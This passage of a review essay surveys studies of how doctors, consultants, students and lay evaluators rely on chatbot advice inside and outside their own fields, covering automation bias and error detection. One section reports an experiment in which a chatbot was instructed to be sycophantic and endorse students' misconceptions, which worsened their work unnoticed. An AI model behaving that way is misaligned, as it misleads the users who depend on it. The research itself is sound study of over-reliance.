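Working alone, the doctors from other specialties did significantly worse than either group of haematologists. After seeing the list, they no longer differed significantly from the haematologists, who did not improve significantly. The non-specialists clearly improved, but with only seven doctors in each group, the results do not prove that they caught up completely.

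Most of the improvement seems to have come from the list of diagnoses, because showing the reasoning as well brought no significant further improvement. The outsiders may have been able to recognise diseases that they hadn't thought of. A cardiologist may not think of a rare blood disease from a patient's notes but may see that it fits when ChatGPT names it. The list can only help in this way if it includes the right disease. In an earlier phase of the study, the best of seven models included it for 70% of patients, and all seven did poorly on POEMS syndrome. The models also tended to do worse on patients whose own doctors had made poorer initial diagnoses, so doctors may often get little help from a chatbot on the cases where they most need it.

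When the list omitted the right diagnosis, the doctors' answers usually stayed the same or got worse. Yu and colleagues conclude that such lists may mislead physicians. But they counted unchanged answers together with worse ones, and a doctor who starts with a wrong diagnosis will often stay wrong after seeing an unhelpful list. They did not report this result separately for haematologists and other doctors.

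Results for strokes are similar. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (2026) describes a system of several language models. With its support, non-specialists' treatment decisions went from 60% to 85% correct, and junior specialists' from 67% to 83%. Expert specialists showed no significant gain. The odds of a correct decision rose about fourfold among junior non-specialists and about threefold among senior ones. That difference could easily be due to chance, so years of practice in another specialty apparently did little to reduce the need for help.

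All of these studies measured the benefit of advice that was right often enough to improve on the non-specialists' own answers. Under those conditions, even accepting the advice uncritically can help, as in the example with 100 answers. So the results support consulting a chatbot outside one's field, but they are poor evidence that outsiders can detect its mistakes.

### Whether specialists are harsher judges

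The neuropathy specialists' reluctance to change their answers suggests that experts judge ChatGPT more harshly than other doctors do. A study of inflammatory bowel disease, a group of chronic conditions that includes Crohn's disease, found the opposite. For *When AI speaks like a specialist*, De Cristofaro, Zorzi and colleagues (2025) collected 25 common patient questions about diet, pregnancy, vaccines, daily life and treatment. ChatGPT-4 answered them, and so did two specialists. Six other specialists in the disease and six gastroenterologists without that expertise then rated the unlabelled answers from 1 to 5.

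The specialists gave an average rating of 4.32 and the non-specialists 3.95. The gap was largest for reliability (4.05 from specialists, 3.40 from non-specialists) and accuracy (4.44 and 3.96), the two scales that seem to depend most on knowing the subject. The groups differed less about whether the answers were easy to understand. De Cristofaro and colleagues contradict these results in their discussion, where they describe the experts as "generally more critical" and say the non-experts often gave higher scores.

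These averages combine ratings of ChatGPT's answers with ratings of the human specialists' answers, so they do not directly show how each group rated ChatGPT. The other published averages make it unlikely that the specialists rated ChatGPT lower than the non-specialists did. Across both groups, ChatGPT's answers scored 4.28 and the human ones 4.05. For the specialists to have rated ChatGPT lower, they would also have had to rate the human answers about three-quarters of a point higher than the non-specialists did. They could hardly have done so by favouring answers they knew to be human, because they correctly identified ChatGPT's answer in only 34% of pairs. Non-specialists did so in 31%, and guessing would have given 50%.

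The most likely explanation is that many of the answers were good and the specialists could tell. A gastroenterologist who is unsure whether a vaccine is safe with a certain drug may take off a point for accuracy, while a specialist who knows the answer gives full marks. Similarly, in the chest X-ray experiment, non-radiologists rejected more of the correct advice than radiologists did. But this evidence is thin, because each group had only six people and a single generous rater could have noticeably moved an average. The researchers also didn't deliberately include errors in the answers, so we can't tell from the ratings who would have caught one.

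Other doctors' ratings do not clearly support the idea that experts judge ChatGPT more harshly. In the study of blood diseases, Yu and colleagues thought that attending haematologists were somewhat more critical of ChatGPT's output, but the difference was not statistically significant. All the doctors gave lower ratings when ChatGPT's list omitted the right diagnosis, but they gave these ratings only after learning the diagnosis, so this does not show that they had noticed the omission themselves.

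*Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses* (Brooks, Blankson and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 52 physicians who ranked unlabelled answers to patients' questions, two from AI models and one from a verified physician. Seniority made little difference to the rankings, and even physicians with more than 15 years in practice generally ranked the AI answers above the human one, though there were only nine in this group. The researchers grouped participants by years in practice and region, not by whether a question fell within their specialty.

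### Deliberate errors in ChatGPT's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with deliberately planted errors. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on advice from a machine. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Between June and August 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult conventional reference sources and ChatGPT-4o's recommendations.

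Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, describes these errors as clinically significant and reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Three other physicians, who didn't know which advice each participant had received, then graded the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

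| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (95% interval −19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (95% interval −26.6 to −10.0) |

The averages understate how much worse the second group did on the cases with errors, because half of its advice was sound. If these physicians did as well as the first group on the three sound cases, they made the right first choice in only about 62% of the flawed ones. That would be nearly 29 points below the physicians who had good advice, even though some of the second group may not have looked at the advice. Because no group worked alone, the gap could reflect harm from bad advice, the absence of good advice, or both.

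Diagnosing patients from written cases is central to a physician's training, so the trial shows that wrong chatbot advice worsens people's performance even in their own field, when they have been taught to be critical and are free to ignore it. Their training may still have helped, but the trial can't show whether it did because everyone who took part had it. The trial's abstract doesn't break down the results by specialty or years of experience, so the mammography results remain the better guide to the effect of experience. There, the most experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions best but still often made mistakes. Sánchez thinks chatbots may increase automation bias because their fluent language can convey more confidence than the answer deserves, but found no study that had tested this directly.

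*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports the counts that the polyneuropathy study lacks. In this study, 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin diseases. After each answer, they saw the choice made by CORA, a language-model system that searches guidelines and textbooks and cites passages from them. The physicians judged whether each passage supported CORA's choice and could then revise their own.

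The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's advice, with 110 answers going from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. They could tell good advice from bad to a useful degree. When they were wrong and CORA was right, they changed to the correct answer 64% of the time. When they were right and CORA was wrong, they gave up the correct answer 35% of the time, which accounts for 17 of the 23 harmful changes. In the other six, a physician dropped a correct answer that CORA had agreed with, so physicians who change an answer after seeing AI advice are not always following it.

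The citations seem to have mattered a great deal. In 48 cases, a physician was right and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the passages supported CORA, but in only eight of the 23 where they thought at least one did. A passage about the right disease can seem to support an answer without establishing it, and these physicians were judging passages in their own field.

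This comparison involves few decisions, and the physicians' judgements were not assigned at random. A physician who was already wavering may have been more inclined to think a citation supported the answer. A hard question could also have made both the wrong answer and its sources look plausible.

Even with CORA's help, the physicians were no more accurate than CORA alone. CORA answered about 86% of the questions in the pool correctly, so these dermatologists would probably have scored higher by accepting all its answers. The neuropathy specialists would have scored about 13 points lower by doing so. Expertise in a field is therefore not always a good reason to overrule a chatbot, though chatbots probably do better on exam questions than with difficult patients.

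### Specialists and generalists given the same wrong advice

No published trial appears to have given specialists and generalists the same wrong chatbot advice and compared how often each group accepted it. The closest study from 2026 compares trainees with fully trained clinicians and uses a simpler kind of AI. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested software that labels sentences in a child's medical notes with the criteria for autism, then suggests whether the child meets them. Twenty-one clinicians each reviewed four real cases, two of them with the software.

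When the software was wrong, trainees never reached the correct decision, while trained clinicians reached it 67% of the time. This is weak evidence that expertise helps, because the published percentages imply that trainees made only four decisions with wrong advice and trained clinicians six. The trained clinicians also did worse when the software was right (56%) than when it was wrong, which suggests that chance played a large part. Both groups were confident whether the software was right or wrong.

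A larger experiment has no specialists in it but does show how often doctors would make the chatbot's mistakes without its help. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The cases were deliberately difficult and included hormonal, neurological and autoimmune diseases that a family doctor might refer to a specialist. In about half of the consultations, chosen at random, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the rest, it produced them without showing them to the doctor. (The paper lists Medsys AI, the assistant's maker, among its authors' affiliations.)

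The doctor's first diagnosis matched the assistant's wrong suggestion in 57% of consultations when the suggestion was displayed and in 40% when it was hidden. The difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, most of the apparent over-reliance was errors the doctors would have made anyway. Such errors particularly complicate comparisons between specialists and generalists, because generalists are likely to make more of them unaided.

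The assistant raised the share of consultations in which one of the doctor's diagnoses was correct from 62% to 75%. The weakest diagnosticians gained most, and the strongest had no measurable gain. The gain was about 44 percentage points in the hardest quarter of cases, but in the easiest quarter the doctors did about eight points worse with help than without it. Cusacovich and colleagues treat these subgroup results as exploratory. They measured both ability and difficulty from the unassisted consultations, so a doctor who happened to do badly in those would have seemed to gain more from the AI. If the loss on easy cases is real, a wrong suggestion can mislead a generalist who would have been right alone, on familiar problems as well as specialist ones.

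## Employees using generative AI to do another occupation's work

Office workers who take on a colleague's job may have much less relevant training than a cardiologist faced with a rare blood disease, who can still draw on a medical education. Managers hope that generative AI will let a programmer write marketing copy or a generalist analyse data, and two large firms have let researchers test this on their staff. The researchers mostly graded the finished work, which is a poor measure of calibrated reliance because someone can submit a good article by pasting in whatever the AI produced, or a bad one by cutting its best sentences.

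### A web article at a trading firm

*The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at IG Group, a British online trading company whose web analysts write articles about investing for its website. The 78 participants were 12 web analysts, 26 marketing specialists and 40 technology specialists, such as developers and data scientists (Rand, 2026, *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*). The marketing specialists had never written such an article but knew roughly what the analysts did. The technology specialists had no background in marketing or writing.

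Every participant first outlined an article, choosing its structure, keywords and main points, and then wrote it. The researchers randomly chose who could use IG's own generative AI tools. According to Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026), IG executives graded each piece of work from 1 to 5. They graded the articles using a scoring chart from the firm's head of research that covered clarity and competence in writing.

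| Average grade | Web analysts | Marketing specialists | Technology specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline without AI | 3.82 | 3.04 | 3.02 |
| Outline with AI | 4.12 | 4.18 | 4.05 |
| Article with AI | 3.96 | 3.92 | about 3.4 |

AI raised the technologists' outlines by a full grade, to the same level as the analysts', but their articles averaged about 3.4 with or without it. (Harvard Business Review gives 3.38 with AI and 3.42 without, while Rand gives 3.42 with AI, so the figures may be swapped in one of the accounts.) The marketing specialists, by contrast, nearly matched the analysts on both tasks when they had AI.

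Vendraminelli and colleagues call the point at which AI stops closing the gap a "GenAI wall", and they think it depends on both the task and the user's distance from the occupation. The outlines written without AI fit this explanation poorly. Marketing specialists were supposed to be much closer to the analysts' work than developers were, but their outlines were no better than the developers'.

Across all participants, AI also reduced the average time for outlining from 63 minutes to 23, and for writing from 87 minutes to 22. If the technologists saved as much time as everyone else, they wrote articles of the same quality in about a quarter of the time. A firm might reasonably find that worthwhile, provided an analyst checked the articles before they went online.

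### Why the technologists' articles did not improve

Iavor Bojinov, one of the researchers, offers an explanation in an article with a former BCG partner's byline beside his own.

Candelon and Bojinov (2026) point out in *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* that an outline follows a template. It lists headings, keywords and points to cover, and even a novice can judge whether an AI's list is sensible. The doctors who recognised a rare blood disease once ChatGPT had named it were in a similar position. Writing an article, however, requires many small decisions about tone, emphasis and what will appeal to the reader, and a developer may not know that some of them exist.

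In interviews, the technologists said they treated the article like technical documentation, which should be short and direct. They took out "marketing spin", cut articles below the length that works best for search engines, and deleted calls to action (lines that urge readers to do something next). One data scientist didn't understand the catchy openings the AI suggested, and admitted, "I added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'"

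In Harvard Business Review's account, by contrast, many technologists copied and pasted the AI's text because they couldn't judge how to improve it. Bojinov made a similar point to Charter, a workplace publication, saying that people working in an area they don't understand may catch something blatantly wrong, but otherwise "we are just performing at the baseline of the model".

Some technologists probably pasted in the AI's drafts and others cut them, but it matters which was more common. If the untouched drafts would have earned about 3.4, the technologists accepted mediocre text, which would be closer to over-reliance, and the analysts and marketing specialists improved it by half a grade. A developer should then ask a marketing colleague for help. If the drafts would have earned 3.9, the technologists made good drafts worse, which would be closer to under-reliance, and the analysts and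 marketing specialists added nothing on average. A developer should then leave the draft alone. Grading some untouched drafts would show which case is correct.

The technologists' edits also suggest a kind of carry-over that isn't in Crichton's anecdote. Developers learn in their own field that good writing is brief, and some applied that rule where IG's graders wanted something else. Their confidence in that rule led them to reject text that a marketing specialist would have kept, and their trust in AI may not have changed. The interviews can't show how much this lowered their grades. The graders were also judging by the firm's standards, and some readers might have preferred the version without the spin.

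### How much 78 people can show

Charter warns that the sample was very small and the tasks were narrow. If half of each group had AI, only about six web analysts wrote with it. If one of those six had scored a point higher, their average would have risen by 0.17, four times the gap between them and the marketing specialists. So the experiment can't establish that marketing specialists with AI write as well as analysts, or that they outline slightly better.

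Some of the other differences are less likely to be due to chance. If individual grades typically varied by about 0.7 within each group, which is a guess, the technologists' one-point gain in outlining would be more than four times its standard error (how far chance alone tends to shift a result). Their half-point deficit in writing, compared with marketing specialists, would be only about twice its standard error, so chance would be a possible but unlikely explanation. AI appeared not to improve the technologists' writing, but it could have raised or lowered their grades by around 0.4 without the study detecting it. On these assumptions, there is good evidence that AI helped the technologists outline, but weaker evidence of a wall.

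Nobody asked the web analysts to write code with AI, so the technologists may just be worse writers than marketing people or may have cared less about the exercise.

### Consultants misled in their own field

An earlier and much larger experiment tested what happens when AI is wrong about work that people know well. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), who used GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023. Far stronger models have since replaced it, so the results no longer show what AI can do, but people may still respond to a wrong answer in much the same way.

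In one half of the experiment, 373 consultants advised the chief executive of a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet that looked complete and notes from interviews with company insiders, but the notes contained details that changed the answer. The researchers and BCG had designed the case so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion without close guidance.

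| | Without AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and a prompting overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time spent | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the argument (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Across both AI groups, consultants were correct 19 percentage points less often than those without AI. The overview given to one of these groups consisted of videos and documents on how to use the tool well. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance, but the overview didn't prevent the error, just as 20 hours of training didn't prevent it among the physicians in Pakistan. The consultants also had more at stake than most participants in such experiments, because their performance could affect their bonuses.

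Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) attributes the failure to over-reliance on AI, not to ignorance of the task. Consultants working without AI were right 84.5% of the time, which supports this explanation because it suggests that most of them could do the work. But they were still wrong 15.5% of the time, so AI didn't cause every error in the groups that used it. At that rate, about half of the errors made with GPT-4 alone and about two-fifths of those made after the overview would have happened anyway.

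Graders who did not know the right answer scored even wrong recommendations roughly one and a half points higher for coherence when they came from consultants with AI than from those without. An executive who knows little about the business may therefore find a wrong recommendation more convincing when AI helped to write it.

The other 385 consultants developed and marketed an idea for a new shoe, a task that suited GPT-4. Those given GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the 18 subtasks than those without it, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated much more highly. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between tasks that suit GPT-4 and tasks that do not a "jagged frontier", because tasks that seem equally hard to a person may fall on either side of it. The consultants' expertise did not enable them to predict where GPT-4 would fail.

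That finding concerns people working in their own field, so it does not show that they would have relied on AI any less wisely outside it. The researchers also chose a case that the model would get wrong, so the size of the loss is weak evidence of what happens in ordinary use.

### Consultants doing data science

BCG then gave consultants work outside their field. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, analysed results from 487 consultants who attempted data-science tasks in March and April 2024. About half could use ChatGPT with GPT-4, a model since superseded, and had brief training in prompting it. The rest learned to use websites that programmers normally consult. Each consultant did two of three tasks, with 90 minutes for each, and 44 of BCG's data scientists did the tasks without AI as a benchmark.

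| Shortfall from the data scientists' average, in percentage points | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning and combining data in Python | 63 | 14 |
| Checking and interpreting statistical work | 32 | 12 |
| Predicting football results | 43 | 26 |

These are large gains for people working outside their field. In BCG's own report, even consultants who had never written code reached 84% of the data scientists' benchmark in the coding task with ChatGPT, compared with 29% without it. The report suggests they managed this because they had cleaned data with other software and knew what a correct result should look like. The marketing specialists at IG could also recognise good work that they could not have produced alone.

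The designers made sure that ChatGPT could not complete any of the tasks correctly by itself. But the coding score gave credit for each correct step, and ChatGPT could have supplied many of those steps unaided, so consultants could have earned points without catching its mistakes. Only five consultants got a perfect score in coding, all of them with ChatGPT. If one of the ten steps behind a list of a company's top five customers is wrong, the list can be wrong too, and a non-programmer may not know which step failed.

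The statistics task comes closer to measuring error detection. Consultants had to check analyses like those ChatGPT might produce and decide how to fix problems in them. Those with ChatGPT scored 20 points higher than those without, so a chatbot can apparently help an outsider check a chatbot's work. They still scored lower than the data scientists, and the overall score does not separate the errors they caught from the sound work they wrongly doubted.

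ChatGPT caused more problems on the football task. BCG reports that it was likely to get the goal wrong if a consultant pasted in the whole task at once, and that people with ChatGPT were misled more often than people without it. Even so, their average score was higher. As in the diagnosis studies, advice can mislead some people while helping the group overall.

Consultants who described themselves as moderately good at coding did 10 to 20 points better with ChatGPT than novices, even on the task that involved no code. BCG thinks coding teaches people to divide a problem into parts they can check. People who had learned to code may instead have been more technically able to begin with.

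When the consultants later answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, those who had used it in the experiment did no better than those who hadn't. They had also become worse at judging what ChatGPT could do. Wiles and colleagues asked both groups how likely GPT-4 was to solve seven general problems, such as choosing a move in noughts and crosses or splitting a restaurant bill. On the four it could not solve, the consultants who had used ChatGPT rated its chances 5 to 10 points higher than the others did. The two groups had been about equally confident before the experiment.

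Consultants who used ChatGPT for data science came to expect more of it on unrelated puzzles. This is evidence that confidence transfers between tasks, whereas Crichton's story is about caution failing to transfer. Because the consultants were randomly assigned to use ChatGPT or not, their temperament or previous experience is unlikely to explain the difference. However, the training in prompting may have contributed, and the puzzles measured trust, not reliance. Consultants who had been the most overconfident before the experiment gained only slightly less from ChatGPT on the data-science tasks than others did.

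Most of these comparisons are between different people, but *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (2026) reports what the same researchers thought about AI in a primary and a secondary field. In their primary field, 80% rated their confidence at 8 or more out of 10, compared with 27% in their secondary field, where they found AI most helpful. One participant learned little new from it about operations management, her main subject, but said it was educating her about labour economics. People may therefore value AI most where they are least able to check it. That can be sensible, as the example with 100 answers showed. These are also opinions about usefulness, and the study did not test whether the answers were right. System administrators interviewed for *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026) said that AI let them attempt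 more advanced tasks but that finishing the job still took expertise.

### Novices debugging with a chatbot

Two small studies looked directly at which suggestions students followed. The students were beginners who knew the basics of machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data. They therefore resemble the inexperienced radiologists more than they do a professional working outside her field.

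In *Who's the Leader?* (Bo, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), eight students spent an hour trying to improve a faulty program that predicted whether people had high incomes. The researchers had planted three problems in the program, and the students could ask ChatGPT 4o-mini anything they liked. The researchers measured success with an F1 score, which is higher when a program finds more of the high earners and wrongly includes fewer other people. The faulty program scored 0.16, and the best achievable score was about 0.32. The students' final scores ranged from 0 to 0.28, so at least one student made the program worse.

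Bo and colleagues classified each exchange by whether the student or ChatGPT led it. The student led when asking planned, specific questions, such as which settings mattered most for this type of model, and ChatGPT led when the student asked what was wrong with the code and then followed its suggestions. Four of the five highest scorers led in at least half of their exchanges. Over-reliance was more common among students who let ChatGPT lead, while students who led ignored good advice more often.

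Taking charge could also go wrong. In one kind of mistake, a student asked for code to standardise the data, a step this type of model doesn't need. ChatGPT supplied the code without questioning the request, and the student relied on it. A user outside their field can thus over-rely on an answer that is correct in itself because they did not know what to ask. A vague question, by contrast, could produce more than ten suggestions, and students sometimes missed the good ones.

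Students who did better on a five-question quiz beforehand ended up with much better programs (a correlation of 0.93), while their ratings of their own experience did not predict their results. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are only suggestive, because the study had eight students. The study also does not show that leading a chatbot makes people more successful, since the students who knew more were probably better able both to lead the chatbot and to fix the program.

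In a second experiment, reported in *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) varied a chatbot's *sycophancy*, its tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Twenty-four students each debugged two machine-learning programs, one with a highly sycophantic chatbot and one with a chatbot that corrected misconceptions. The two chatbots behaved alike when the student had no misconception. The researchers encouraged students to state their beliefs in their questions, which gave the sycophantic chatbot something to agree with.

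With the sycophantic chatbot, students corrected fewer of their mistaken beliefs, spent more time following unhelpful advice and produced worse programs. They relied on the two chatbots to a similar degree, so the extra over-reliance seems to have come from the worse advice rather than a greater willingness to take it. Students who could detect errors should have relied less on the chatbot that kept endorsing those errors. In interviews, 71% said they had noticed no difference between the two, and on average the students rated them equally helpful and reliable.

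The experiment probably exaggerates the contrast between ordinary chatbots. The researchers gave the system the solutions so that it could recognise each student's misconceptions, which a normal chatbot would have to work out for itself, and they instructed one version to endorse those misconceptions. Still, the experiment points to the danger that a chatbot will adjust its answer to a mistake in the question. The X-ray studies could not detect this because CHEST-AI gave the same diagnosis whatever the physician believed. Experts are likely to make more such mistakes outside their own field than in it.

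## Scientists and lay evaluators checking answers in fields they do not know

Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can look it up, and time and a search engine might make up for not knowing the subject. In the best test of this, scientists answered very hard exam questions, with no chatbot involved.

### Half an hour with the web

GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A") is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Rein and colleagues published it in 2023 as a test for AI models. Scientists who had PhDs or were studying for them wrote the questions and then answered one another's, in their own field and in the other sciences. When answering questions outside their field, they could use any website but no chatbot.

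Experts got 65% of questions right in their own field, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). In other fields they got 34%, despite spending more than half an hour per question on average. Each question had four options, so guessing would have given 25%. Someone who guessed whenever they didn't know the answer would need to know 12% of the answers to score 34%, and 53% to score 65%. The real gap may be wider, because some of the experts' errors in their own field were slips on very difficult questions. Rein and colleagues, quoted in From the New World's *gpqa is not a reasoning benchmark*, put the experts' score at 74% after a cautious allowance for these slips.

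This is unusually good evidence about ability. It comes close to the design in which doctors and lawyers each answer both medical and legal questions. The outsiders were trained scientists with a financial incentive to do well, and the insiders came from the same pool of people, so differences in schooling or diligence can hardly explain the 31-point gap. The outsiders lacked knowledge of the field and didn't acquire it in half an hour of searching.

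Unlike the doctors who recognised a rare blood disease once ChatGPT had named it, people answering GPQA questions outside their own field could seldom recognise the right answer, even though it was one of the four options on the screen.

However, the question writers were trying to make the questions hard for non-experts. A score of 34% is therefore weak evidence of how outsiders would do with everyday questions, such as whether two common medicines are safe together. GPQA Diamond is even more selective, with 198 questions from the full set that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. No one saw a chatbot's answer, so the results can't show how many wrong ones these scientists would have accepted. Accuracy also doesn't measure whether the outsiders knew how badly they were doing. This matters because a chemist who realises that she is guessing about genetics can still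 ask a geneticist.

When the GPQA questions came out in 2023, GPT-4 scored 39%, so a non-expert would have done little better by copying its answers than by searching. UK Government BEIS's *GPQA*, a page of test results, gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro 92.9% on the Diamond questions in December 2025, against 69.7% for human experts. By then, a non-expert would have done far better by copying the model than by searching for half an hour, but would have been very unlikely to find the 7% it got wrong.

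Experts may adjust somewhat to how much they know about a topic. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) had experts judge research reports, then showed them where a model had judged differently and let them keep their own view or switch. They deferred to the model more often on topics further from their expertise, which is sensible if they knew less about them. But the exercise covered only ten questions at each of two levels of expertise, and experts kept their own view in similar proportions at both, so the difference can't have been large.

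### Cross-examining a chatbot

In the two experiments in *Confirmation bias*, Modulo Research asked its evaluators to judge an AI's answers, three quarters of which were correct. In the instructions for both, it told them only that the AI was right most of the time but not always.

The first experiment had 192 participants in Britain. For each of four two-choice questions, they gave an answer on their own, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then answered again. They typically spent about seven minutes on a question and could not consult anything else. The instructions included some tactics, such as resetting the conversation and asking again to see whether the chatbot contradicted itself.

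Participants were right 55% of the time at first, barely better than chance, so few can have known the subjects well. Talking with the chatbot raised their accuracy to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting its direct answer to every question.

GPT-3.5's direct answer was wrong in 192 cases, one for each participant, and participants reached the right answer in 72 of them (38%). Their overall score implies that they were right in about 82% of the cases where GPT-3.5 was right. They therefore had some ability to detect errors, but they did not correct most of them, and they got some questions wrong that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly.

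Even the 38% overstates how well participants caught GPT-3.5's errors. In 20 of the 72 cases, GPT-3.5 switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 12, the participant had learned nothing useful, already knew the answer, had broken the rules by consulting an outside source, or seemed to have entered the opposite of what they meant. That leaves 40 cases, about a fifth of GPT-3.5's errors, in which participants drew out a contradiction or pieced the answer together from its responses. Drawing out contradictions may work less well on newer models if they contradict themselves less.

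Half of the participants also read an argument for each option before they started. Their final accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They moved less towards GPT-3.5's answer, and they were right more often when that answer was wrong. The researchers had not planned that last comparison, but it tentatively suggests that reading an argument for each option helps people resist a wrong answer.

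### Twenty minutes of research

The second experiment gave people much more opportunity to check GPT-4's answers. Its 106 participants were freelancers in Britain who had already completed a short version of the task conscientiously. Over several weeks, each worked through 48 two-choice questions on law, surgery and Lojban. They gave a probability for each option before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and again after about 20 minutes of online research without AI. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Ten more people did the research without seeing an AI answer.

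| | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Web research alone | 73% | 12 points |
| GPT-4's answer, then web research | 74% | 4 points |
| GPT-4's answer and research questions, then web research | 73% | 6 points |
| Accepting every GPT-4 answer | 75% | 0 |

The averages are almost identical, but scores varied much more (had a larger standard deviation) among the ten people who worked alone. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 participants who saw GPT-4's answer, and two scored only 50% and 58%. People who saw GPT-4's answer mostly scored close to 75%, as they would if they had agreed with it on most questions.

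Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, but the two high scores suggest that the web held enough information to answer most of these questions, at least for people who were good at finding it. People can sometimes check answers outside their field, though the GPQA results might suggest otherwise. If the pattern is real, GPT-4's answer helped weak researchers but hindered strong ones.

GPT-4's research questions did not help. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to guide a non-expert's research productively. In the first of two waves of participants, people who received the questions did slightly worse than people who didn't.

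On average, participants' research roughly doubled the odds they assigned to the correct answer, mainly because GPT-4 was usually right and research made them surer of its answer. The most worrying result is that they also became surer of GPT-4's answer when it was wrong. The same thing happened in the second wave, when participants earned an extra $15 for every correct answer.

### Why checking made people surer of wrong answers

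Modulo Research explains this by *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Participants expected GPT-4 to be right, so finding support for any of its claims may have made them more confident in its conclusion too.

One of the Lojban questions shows how easily a participant could check a claim that had no bearing on the answer. It asked which of two sentences was the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." Both options began with the same words, which GPT-4 translated as "At the funeral, I". A participant could look those words up, find the translation correct, and feel reassured, but still be no closer to choosing between the options. The options differed only in the word for "cry", and an expert would see at once that this was the word to check. The doctors who accepted wrong X-ray suggestions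 with largely accurate explanations may have made a similar mistake.

Explanations other than confirmation bias could produce the same result. GPT-4 learned from text much like the pages that participants were searching, so the sources behind its errors could also have misled an unbiased researcher. Or the effort of searching may have made people more confident in whichever answer they already favoured. Testing whether people who work without an AI answer drift towards the same wrong options would help to separate these explanations from confirmation bias.

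Some of the rise may have been reasonable. A person who can't tell GPT-4's right answers from its wrong ones should give every answer, including the wrong ones, a 75% chance of being right. Participants who started below that level would have become better calibrated overall by becoming more confident in all of its answers. Confidence well above 75% would still be unjustified, and this explanation would mean that the research had done little to expose errors.

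Sixteen of the participants, counting those who worked without AI, had professional experience or advanced training in medicine, and ten had it in law. All of them answered questions in four fields. Modulo Research found no clear link between such experience and overall performance. It would need to compare answers by field to learn whether the lawyers resisted GPT-4's errors better in law than in surgery, although ten lawyers might be too few to show much.

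### When people and a chatbot beat the chatbot alone

An earlier experiment, by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, was more encouraging. People who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than unaided people or the model alone. The researchers suggested that cross-examining the model had helped.

*Confirmation bias* reanalyses their data and offers a less flattering explanation. On questions of factual knowledge, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Longer questioning would be unlikely to go with worse results if it had exposed the model's errors. People may instead have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer when they didn't. As long as they knew some things that the model did not, this would make their answers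 more accurate than those of people or the model alone, even if nobody detected an error.

The message counts don't prove this, because harder questions probably led to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern did not appear on reading-comprehension questions. But if the explanation is right, the advantage depends on the user's own knowledge, which people lack outside their field. It will also shrink as models' knowledge grows.

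Good intentions are therefore unlikely to be enough to calibrate people's reliance. GPQA's outsiders had incentives and time, and Modulo Research's freelancers had both as well as a warning that the AI made mistakes. The participants who earned $15 per correct answer still averaged only about 75%. Payment did make people more willing to say "I don't know" in the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, so motivation can make people more cautious. Telling which answers deserve the caution takes knowledge or some kind of help. (These participants were also paid to check, and many ordinary users may not bother.)

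### Evidence, explanations and opposing arguments

Researchers have recently tested several ways to help people judge answers in subjects they do not know. The results favour showing people the evidence rather than the AI's opinion of it.

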